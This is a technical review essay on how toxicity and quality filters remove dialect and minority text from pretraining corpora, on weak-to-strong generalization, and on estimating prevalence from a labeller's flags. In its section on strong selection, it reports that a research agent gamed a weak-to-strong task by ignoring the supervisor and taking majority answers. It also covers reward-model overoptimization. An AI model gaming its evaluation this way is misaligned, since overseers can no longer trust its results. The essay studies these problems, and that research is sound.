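Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text that is written in African-American English or mentions minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), drawing partly on a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, describes two causes. Paid annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, so some of the training labels are wrong. A lot of real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, and a classifier can learn to treat them as signs of toxicity even if every training label is right.

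*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that, after the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the trained model's continuations that Perspective API still scored as probably toxic contained the word "gay".

Filtering with word lists causes similar errors. Dodge and colleagues (2021) reported that the banned-word list used to build the C4 corpus removed a disproportionate amount of African-American English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Data Caricatures*, using a classifier that estimates how closely a text matches the language of different groups on Twitter. The classifier attributed 447,032 documents to African-American English in the version of C4 made without the word list, and 280,604 in the version made with it. The list removed about 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents.

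The dialect classifier is unreliable on web pages, so this difference is less striking than it would otherwise be. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents and found features of the dialect in 45% of those classified with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those classified with more than 90% confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. Such pages might well contain banned words for reasons unrelated to dialect, so the 37% mixes a bias against the dialect with a bias against this kind of page.

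Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages from another corpus. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages that the same classifier labeled as African-American English than to pages it labeled as the English associated with white Americans. These averages do not show how many pages each filter would remove at a real cutoff.

Another of their experiments, which relied on the dialect classifier for only some of its text, compared rap lyrics, tweets, and transcribed conversations with African Americans. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the conversations over both other sources, and 12 favored the tweets over the lyrics. The filters therefore respond to genre and vocabulary as well as to grammar. Transcribed conversations are rare online, so a corpus made from the web contains little of the kind of African-American English that filters favor most.

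### Who disappears from the corpus

A filter can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for the names of real people in about 100,000 web documents at a time, used Wikidata to find each person's gender and origin, and counted the mentions that seven filters would remove. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. Five of the filters gave these results, averaged over five samples:

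| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality, with Wikipedia as the good examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, with pages linked from Reddit as the good examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

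The toxicity classifier removes mentions of women two to three times as often as mentions of men, but both rates are below 1%. A model is unlikely to learn noticeably less about women from 99.1% of the mentions than from all of them. Even the word list reduces mentions of Western women by only about 2% relative to mentions of Western men. The quality filters have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The last one keeps 67% of the mentions of Western women and 55% of the mentions of Western men, which raises the ratio of women to men by about a fifth.

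A small average loss can hide a large loss in one place, as the formula for passing rates implies. Among the mentions of Western women that the toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common occupations of Western women in the whole sample. A developer may want to remove pornography, but the same filters would also remove a sentence about an actor's lawsuit or retirement if it contained a word that triggered them.

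Quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters. The quality filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences was about 1.25 times as high in the filtered text as in the unfiltered text.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, reports much more alarming figures. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 word list flagged 77% of those that mention transgender people, 49% of those that mention cisgender people and 99% of those that mention Central Americans. Because the audit counted only flagged sentences, these percentages don't give the chance that a filter removes a sentence about transgender people from a corpus.

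The audit's figures also don't allow a simple comparison between groups. Suppose a word list flags 3% of the sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags another 3% of the sentences about the first group but none about the second. The word list would then account for half of the flagged sentences about the first group and all of those about the second, even though it flags both groups at the same rate. The audit's figures may reflect a real bias, but shares of flagged sentences can't establish its size.

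Of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, the word list flagged 99%, the fastText toxicity classifier flagged 8%, and HateBERT, a classifier trained partly on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. A developer who replaced the list with either classifier would remove very different text, but would also introduce new errors. The fastText classifier, for example, flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

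The four filters also missed some of the same sentences. Stranisci and colleagues gave 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged to MD-Judge, a safety model with about seven billion parameters. It marked 2,948 as toxic or as harmful representations of people, a subject that three of the four filters are meant to cover. MD-Judge makes mistakes too, so some of these are false alarms. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure doesn't measure the filters' usual precision, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

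### From the corpus into the model

None of the audits above trained a language model, which is the only way to find out how the missing text affects one. A corpus can lose a third of its text in a dialect with little effect on the model if the remaining two-thirds are enough to learn from, but a smaller loss can do more damage if the missing text was the only source of certain words.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* comes closest to the case of a pretraining filter. It trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, with and without filtering by Perspective, for the same number of steps, and measured their loss on text by or about different groups. Some text is harder to predict whatever the training data, so the paper compared groups by how much the loss increased from the unfiltered to the filtered model.

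Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for female actors rose more. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than sentences about European Americans (3.46 compared with 3.68). Filtering therefore introduced a new difference rather than only enlarging an old one. Tweets in African-American English were already harder to predict than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

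These results show that a filtered model loses more ability on some groups' text than on others', but not that wrong labels are the only cause. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, and a model trained on the rest was about as good at predicting C4 as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. Text about a minority may share vocabulary with abuse aimed at that minority, so even a filter that removed all the abuse and nothing else might make the model somewhat worse at the harmless text.

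Xu and colleagues tested four ways to reduce the toxicity of a smaller model, GPT-2 medium, after pretraining. One trained the model further on comments that people had labelled harmless, which is similar to filtering. Two used labelled comments to steer the model's word choices during generation. The fourth generated ten answers and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, so lower is better.

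With one of the steering methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. The dialect test used pairs of tweets with the same content in white-aligned and African-American English, which rules out differences in subject. The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions. As the strength of the other steering method increased, this ratio grew to almost 400. That setting is far too strong for practical use, but the trend shows that stronger steering against toxicity raised perplexity proportionally more on African-American English.

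Crowdworkers also noticed the damage when they compared GPT-2's continuations with those of the modified models, for 50 prompts in each variety of English. All the modified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African-American English. One was given the African-American English version of the start of a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and it continued with a remark about being in heaven.

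Xu and colleagues blame the biased labels for the gap between dialects, and the pattern across four methods supports them. But all four methods learned from the same comments, which differ from tweets in many ways. Xu and colleagues mention this mismatch as a partial explanation for the general loss of quality. It could also explain some of the gap between dialects, since African-American English on Twitter may differ from the comments even more than white-aligned English does.

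A cleaner experiment would train three models on corpora of equal size. The first corpus would come from a labeller that wrongly flags a dialect more often than other text, the second from a labeller with the same number of errors spread evenly, and the third from random sampling. If only the first model became worse at the dialect, the pattern of the labels would have to be the cause.

### Small losses can hide large absences

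Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. They say much less about how often the model would write such text itself. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* makes this precise for a filter that checks a model's output. If every text has at least a chance ε of being accepted, and a text is n tokens long, the filter can raise the loss per token on that text by at most

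−ln(ε) ÷ n

By the formula for passing rates, accepting a text only 1% of the time makes it at most 100 times rarer, which adds at most ln(100), or about 4.6, to the loss on the whole text. For a text of 100 tokens, that is at most 0.046 per token. A model could therefore almost stop writing about female actors with little change in its per-token loss.

The bound applies to output filters, but *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* warns that similar concerns apply to filtering training data. A large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of a problem, but a small gap is only weak evidence that there is none. A more direct test would be to count how often a model mentions a group when the prompt doesn't call for a particular one.

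### Tests of regional knowledge

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* tests whether an English classifier, taught to score other languages through translated pages, favours English-speaking culture. The adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier selected the top 10% of pages in each language. Billion-parameter models, each trained on the selected pages in one of four languages, averaged 36.0% on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, compared with 35.3% for models whose pages were selected by a classifier trained on examples in many languages.

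A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, took a test of cultural knowledge called CulturalBench:

| Labeller for the last phase of training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before the last phase) | 57.6% |
| Trained on examples in many languages | 61.4% |
| English labeller, adapted with many languages | 61.6% |
| English labeller, adapted with English text only | 59.3% |

The adapted labeller did no worse than the multilingual one, and the version adapted only with English text did slightly worse. The last phase of training covered 63 billion tokens, after 9.5 trillion in earlier training, so the labels had little chance to do harm. There are also few questions about each country. The only two scores for France, 64.3% and 57.1%, could differ by a single question out of 14.

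This comparison tests the adaptation, not the original labeller. If both the English rubric and the multilingual examples undervalued, say, Japanese local history, the models would do equally badly and the comparison would not reveal the bias. The paper's conclusion explicitly assumes an unbiased English labeller. A comparison with unfiltered text is more useful. Among billion-parameter models trained on 21 languages, the one trained on pages chosen by the adapted labeller scored 29.1% on INCLUDE, and the one trained on unfiltered pages scored 28.2%. The labeller evidently did not destroy regional knowledge overall, though the average could hide losses in some languages.

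### What better benchmark scores answer

Biased filters still make better models, which gives developers a strong reply to most of these complaints. Turki and colleagues' Spanish model averaged 36.4% on seven tests when trained without filtering and 38.6% with their multilingual labeller. Nait Saada and colleagues showed that it can help when a labeller's choices differ from its good examples. They first used OpenOrca to select a fifth of the web as an enlarged set of good examples, big enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%. They then trained a new labeller on the same set, and a model trained on the labeller's top 1% of pages scored 53.8%.

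According to the paper, the dropped examples mostly resembled poor web pages, so removing them helped. The paper also reports results for CRISP, a method that selects pages so that their mix matches the good examples as closely as possible. With OpenOrca, CRISP produced a model that predicted the good examples better but did worse on the benchmark. A developer who wants high scores should therefore prefer the labeller that matches its examples less closely.

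This answers the objection that such labellers are useless because they don't measure quality. Something of value may still have been lost, since a benchmark can only detect losses in what it tests. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests draw on sources such as exam questions and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African-American English. The labeller and the evaluation can even share sources. Turki and colleagues' examples of good text included questions from INCLUDE and from a multilingual version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, and their evaluation used questions from both families. A labeller that selects text resembling a test is likely to improve the model's score on that test.

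The line-by-line labeller in *FinerWeb-10BT* had the most trouble with offensive lines, and most of its errors were poor lines marked as clean. Models trained on the filtered text still did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, than models trained on the unfiltered text, even with up to 25% less data. HellaSwag does not measure how often a model writes something offensive, so its scores would not show any such effect from the lines the labeller missed.

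Another reply is that a filter is supposed to reduce coverage somewhat. Deas and colleagues' readers give this some support. They judged 29% of the African-American English that survived C4's word list inappropriate for a language model to write, and the share was higher in the version without the list. They also thought that about half of the surviving texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some were advertisements imitating it. Restoring everything the filter removed would bring back a good deal of text that speakers of the dialect don't want a model to copy, although the three readers agreed very little about what was inappropriate.

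Even so, a model needs to understand more kinds of text than it should write. Deas and colleagues mention a study in which African-American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English, but those users may still want to write to the chatbot in their own dialect. Deleting text in that dialect takes away the model's ability both to understand it and to write it. Conditional training suits this case better, provided the labeller can recognise harmless writing in the dialect.

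## Whether a model can become better than its labeller

A language model trained on a labelled corpus is usually much more capable than the labeller. Some researchers expect this to help. A capable model already represents ideas such as "threat" or "insult" well, so it may learn the idea behind the labels and ignore the mistakes, which fit the idea badly. Others expect the opposite, because training rewards the model for matching the labels, and a capable model can predict the labeller's mistakes too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that most later work builds on, and its results partly support both views.

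### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they let a small model stand in for the people. They fine-tuned this supervisor on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. A second copy of the larger model, trained on correct labels, gave an upper limit. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

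PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (upper limit − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the upper limit is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. In almost every setting the student beat its supervisor, but by very different amounts:

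| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language-understanding datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Larger gains, especially for large students |
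| Choosing the answer people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

For the language datasets, the extra method rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For chess, the labeller's labels were used to train a slightly larger model, which then labelled data for a larger one, and so on up to the student. For preferences, the student first trained on the text of the conversations without any labels.

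The preference task is the most similar to labelling a corpus by preference, and it had the worst results. It used the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, in which people compared answers to the same request. Burns and colleagues leave the reason for the weak result as an open question.

### How much the students copied

The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the preference task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before training had finished one pass through the labels. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students repeated some of the mistakes.

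Larger students repeated fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has trouble learning another model's errors from limited fine-tuning data. With unlimited data, they would expect plain training to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. A labelled corpus, with billions of documents, is much closer to that limit than a fine-tuning set.

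They also compared different kinds of error while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. Using simple classifiers on a set of science questions, they first gave the supervisor a subset of the student's features, so that the student could in principle reproduce every mistake. The student barely improved on its labels. When they replaced those mistakes with random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also tried putting all the errors on the longest questions, and students learned to reproduce these much faster than a real model's errors. The students were the same size throughout, so the different results came from the pattern of the errors.

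### Ten wordings of one threat

A small example shows why. Suppose a corpus contains one threat in ten wordings, and the student represents them so similarly that it has to give all ten the same score. The correct label for each is 1 (unwanted), and the labeller gives a 0 to each wording it misses. The score that fits the labels best is their average, so if the labeller misses one wording, the student settles on 0.9. The table gives average squared errors. "Misfit" is the average squared difference between the student's score and the labels it learned from:

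| Wordings the labeller misses | Labeller's error | Student's error | Misfit | Wordings the student misses at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, the student's error is the labeller's error minus the misfit. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the labeller's by at least the misfit. The student's solution is the point nearest to the labels within the set of functions it can learn. If that set contains the truth and every blend of its own members, the line from the solution to the labels and the line from the solution to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The result then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.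 *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

A poor fit to the labels can be a sign of improvement only if the student can learn the truth, because a student too crude for the task would also fit them badly. Squared error can mislead as well. In the third row, it falls from 0.60 to 0.36, yet the student now passes all ten wordings, including the four that the labeller caught.

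Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, deal with decisions instead of scores. They call two texts neighbours if, for example, one is a paraphrase of the other, and assume that the student usually gives neighbours the same label. If most of a wrongly labelled text's neighbours have correct labels, the student can match the wrong label only by getting those neighbours wrong, which raises its training loss. Their condition uses a number c. Any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled texts, making up a share u of all such texts, must have neighbours among more than c × u of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that is consistent across neighbours,

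true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the share of wrong labels and must be below one half. When c is large and the student fits the labels well, the true error can be far below α. When c is 0, the formula allows the student to be as wrong as its labels, or worse.

They tried this on film reviews, using a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative for the reverse. Among the negative reviews the rule covered, 11% had the wrong label and c was about 0.85. A simple classifier trained on these labels was wrong on at most 4% of them in five runs. Among the positive reviews, 33% had the wrong label and c was about 0.50, and the classifier's error reached 35%. One training run can therefore reduce the errors in one class but not in the other.

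The last row of the table shows a blind spot. All ten wordings have the wrong label, so none has a correctly labelled neighbour among the others. The student fits the labels perfectly, so the misfit is zero, and neither theorem guarantees any improvement.

Whether something is a blind spot also depends on the student. Suppose the labeller flags blunt threats and misses only those worded as friendly advice. In the most hopeful case, the student groups texts by what the writer intends, so it places the two kinds of threat close together, and the correct labels on the blunt ones could teach it to flag the veiled ones too. But a student that can do this can almost certainly recognise a friendly tone as well, and a rule that also uses tone fits the labels better, so training favours that rule when there are enough labels.

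In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out exactly how the outcome depends on the student for a class of simple learners. Such a student inherits the labelling errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in two different scenarios, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that, without some information about the true answers, even unlimited unlabelled data is not always enough to determine whether a student will improve on its labels.

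### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Theorists have not agreed on what causes the improvement. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations assume that the student has greater capacity, that its training includes stronger penalties on complexity, or that training stops before the student has absorbed the labeller's errors. The last two both keep the student from fitting the labels too closely, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training too long on weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic because, in its framework, training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer.

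In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied labellers that rely on misleading clues, such as identifying an animal as a cow because there is a pasture in the background. A minority of pictures break the pattern. In their model, a student trained on enough labels always improves on its labeller if this minority makes up the same share of the labeller's training data and of the data it labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. A similar mismatch is easy to create when labelling a corpus. About three-quarters of the material that Rathi and Radford used to train their labeller came from academic papers, but they ran it on web pages. To address the mismatch, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is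 most confident about, which helped consistently on image tasks.

The weak result on preferences has largely held up. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers labelled by models with 1 to 1.7 billion, then tested these students on other preference datasets. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the dataset it was trained on. PGR becomes very large when the supervisor is already close to the upper limit, and a gain of 1.23 points across a gap of 0.08 would produce this figure. The same student's transfer to another dataset about harmlessness was slightly negative. Transfer improved when Le and colleagues penalised students for moving their internal representations far from those they had after pretraining, though one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

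In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a much more favourable result in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working as research agents. Two people had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Their best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

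The 0.97 calls for caution because true labels guided the choice of method, although the students never trained on them. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels. Someone labelling a corpus would have no such server. The results on mathematics and programming are therefore better evidence, although they too involved some tuning.

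One of the agents' methods addresses errors that vary with the text. Noisy labels alone cannot reveal such errors, so the method also uses which answer in each pair the student prefers before training. From this it estimates how reliable the supervisor is on that pair, and corrects the label accordingly. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original tests. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

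### When the student is itself a labeller

A corpus labeller is usually weaker than the teacher model it learned from. Rathi and Radford tested the reverse, because developers may have only a poor source of labels. They trained a weak labeller on top of a model with 13 million parameters, used it to label fresh text, and trained a labeller with 224 million parameters on those labels. The larger labeller was more accurate than the weak one when the labels applied to single tokens, but consistently less accurate when they applied to whole documents.

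They give no cause for the difference, but Lang and colleagues' condition may explain it. A medical word occurs thousands of times in similar surroundings, so a wrongly labelled occurrence has many correctly labelled neighbours. Documents have fewer close neighbours. There were also far fewer documents than tokens, at most about 64,000 compared with some four million.

In another test that fits this account, they gave every token its document's label, so "the" counted as medical in a medical article. A token labeller trained on these crude labels was only slightly worse than one trained on detailed labels, presumably because "the" appears in both kinds of document while "catheter" appears almost only in medical ones. Most corpus labels apply to whole documents, where the test found no improvement.

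### What a tag comes to mean

The models in these experiments all output a label, so they can correct the labeller's mistakes by outputting a different one. A language model trained on filtered text learns to produce the text itself, including the threats that the filter missed, no matter how well it can recognize them as threats.

Conditional training does supply labels, in the form of tags. Random errors only make the tags less informative, because the model can't tell from an insult's text whether the labeller missed it. But if the labeller tags every veiled threat as "good", the model, especially a capable one, can learn that "good" text includes veiled threats.

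*Beyond Safe Data* places a verdict after each passage, which makes the model trained on this text a student in Burns and colleagues' sense. The model may well therefore average out its labeller's random errors.

Developers can sharpen a blurred tag by favouring text more strongly the likelier it is to pass. Suppose they weight each kind of text by its chance of passing, g(x), raised to a power k, where k = 1 is the ordinary tag. Reinforcement learning has the same effect if the reward is the logarithm of g(x), with k equal to 1 ÷ β, so a weaker penalty for leaving the starting point means a higher k. Take a labeller that catches 90% of insults and passes 98% of acceptable text, both at random, but passes every veiled threat:

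| k | Insults | Veiled threats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no labels) | 0.9% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.009% | 0.11% |
| 10 | almost none | 0.12% |
| 100 | almost none | 0.76% |

Stronger selection removes the text that the labeller misses at random. It also makes veiled threats, the labeller's blind spot, more common, because the labeller occasionally rejects acceptable text but never rejects veiled threats.

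### Selecting hard for approval

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of strong selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model play the part of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stronger, the score from the smaller model kept rising. The score from the large one rose, levelled off and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the best, the true gain followed

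gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones. The gain peaks when d is a ÷ 2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n, so d is about 1.2 for the best of ten and 2.4 for the best of a thousand. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Larger reward models and more training labels raised the peak.

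Averaging several reward models helps, but only as far as their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that averaging reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some mistakes.

A research agent in Wen and colleagues' study provides an example of this. On the mathematics task, it noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. The researchers had to detect this before they could disqualify the entry.

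Sampling once under a "good" tag is relatively mild selection. The danger grows if developers generate many answers and keep the one the labeller scores highest, or use its score as a reward later in training. Students that improve on their labels might be less vulnerable to this, but Burns and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Models that label the text of later models

The labels for a model's corpus often come from an earlier model that was itself trained on a filtered corpus. Meta reported in 2024 that Llama 2 had produced the training data for Llama 3's quality classifiers. Llama 3 then scored the sample pages for FineWeb-Edu. Rathi and Radford's labeller learned its text representations from a mixture that was half FineWeb-Edu, and they then ran it on FineWeb-Edu itself.

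Pretraining a labeller on machine-selected text does not necessarily make it worse. Rathi and Radford pretrained a 65-million-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, and it was slightly better at finding medical tokens than a general model six times its size. They suspect the educational text was part of the reason.

Rathi and Radford also tested models trained on text with the medical content removed. Simple classifiers built on these models could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as classifiers built on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the classifiers built on the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A teacher trained on filtered text may therefore recognise a removed subject as a whole but still do badly at applying a standard that allows some of it and forbids the rest, as preference standards tend to do. Rathi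 and Radford did not filter a new corpus with these models' labels, so they tested only half of the loop.

How errors build up over several rounds depends on how many each teacher inherits. Suppose that every new teacher repeats a share r of its predecessor's misses and newly misses another 2% of unwanted text. The miss rate settles at 2% ÷ (1 − r), which is 4% if r is 0.5 and 20% if r is 0.9. If teachers inherit every miss, the rate rises by two percentage points each round. These invented numbers are not a forecast, since teachers also become more capable and developers rewrite their standards. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as their abilities grow, which would raise r.

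Rathi and Radford also note that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and that labellers with such an advantage become harder to find as the trained models grow. A developer training the most capable model in the world has to label its corpus with something weaker.

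## Checking the labels against human judgement

Suppose developers delete everything that a labeller flags, train a model that reproduces the remaining text perfectly, and then use the same labeller to grade what the model writes. The grade will be perfect, because the model writes only kinds of text that the labeller passes. In the trillion-token example, about 0.1% of the output would still be unwanted. A real model doesn't fit its data perfectly, so the labeller will flag some of its output, but those flags don't measure how much unwanted text the labeller misses. Korbak and colleagues graded their models with the same scorers that had labelled the training data.

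A separate grader avoids this problem, but a larger share of its flags are false alarms as the model improves, because precision falls with prevalence. If training cuts the unwanted share of a model's output a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, the share flagged by a grader with the invented labeller's error rates falls only fivefold, from 10.8% to 2.1%.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found a similar pattern when people graded the models. Perspective had filtered the training data for some of these models and scored the output of all of them. For each setting, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations. Their average scores fell along with Perspective's, so the models really had become less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged a smaller share to be toxic as the detoxification got stronger, until most were false alarms. These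 samples are small, with only three continuations scoring that high for the model that combined all three treatments.

Perspective's scores also differed from human ratings on dialect. After the strictest filtering, Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors of about the same size, so their ratings gave no evidence that prompts in African-American English led to more toxic text.

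Google is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, and language models will probably take over much of its work, but they also make predictable errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared several models with crowd raters on news comments. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The bias mostly disappeared in conversations with chatbots, so it may matter more for labelling forum posts than for grading an assistant.

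Using several classifiers helps to some extent. *TIDIER* (2026), which tries to make an image generator produce less hateful content, scored the same images with three other classifiers. The absolute scores differed, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. This rules out an improvement that only one classifier can detect, but the improvement could still depend on an error that all the classifiers share.

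Automatic classifiers sometimes match human judgement well. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), two annotators agreed with a safety classifier on at least 95% of a model's answers. Before editing, the classifier flagged 84 English answers as unsafe and the annotators flagged 88. After editing, the classifier flagged seven and the annotators three. The editing clearly worked, but at least four of the classifier's seven remaining flags were false alarms.

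### Estimating prevalence from flags

Developers always know what share of a corpus their labeller flagged. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to turn such a share into an estimate of prevalence, for use in medical screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. If w is the share of acceptable text that the labeller wrongly flags, then

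share flagged = recall × prevalence + w × (1 − prevalence)

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged − w) ÷ (recall − w)

The invented labeller has a recall of 90% and a w of 2%, and it flags 2.88% of the corpus. The formula gives 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, or 1%, which is correct.

Developers usually measure recall on a test set, and it may well be lower on real web pages. With the same 2.88% flagged and the same w, the answer changes as follows:

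| True recall on the corpus | Prevalence | Unwanted tokens missed, per trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1 billion |
| 75% | 1.2% | 3 billion |
| 60% | 1.5% | 6 billion |
| 45% | 2.0% | 11 billion |
| 30% | 3.1% | 22 billion |

If recall is really 30%, prevalence is about three times the original estimate, but the amount of missed text is 22 times as large. The model will learn from the missed text, so a moderate error in estimated prevalence can hide a very large error in the amount of text that matters for training.

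The result is even more sensitive to w. The formula gives a prevalence of 1.22% if w is 1.8%, and 0.77% if w is 2.2%. To measure w to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 19,000 acceptable documents. An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how imprecise the estimate can be when the validation set is small. On a rapid HIV test, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the test's false-positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV.

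If the labeller flags less than w, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but a zero doesn't mean that the problem is absent. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automatic check on a food-ordering chatbot that flagged none of 100 conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. No correction can recover those defects from zero flags. The check was weak, since it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The language model behind it had often noted suspected bugs, but the check didn't use those notes.

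A blind spot in the labeller also goes unnoticed if the test set has no examples of it. Suppose another 0.5% of the corpus consists of veiled threats that the labeller never flags. True prevalence is then 1.5%, but the labeller flags 2.87% of the corpus instead of 2.88%, and the formula still gives 0.99%.

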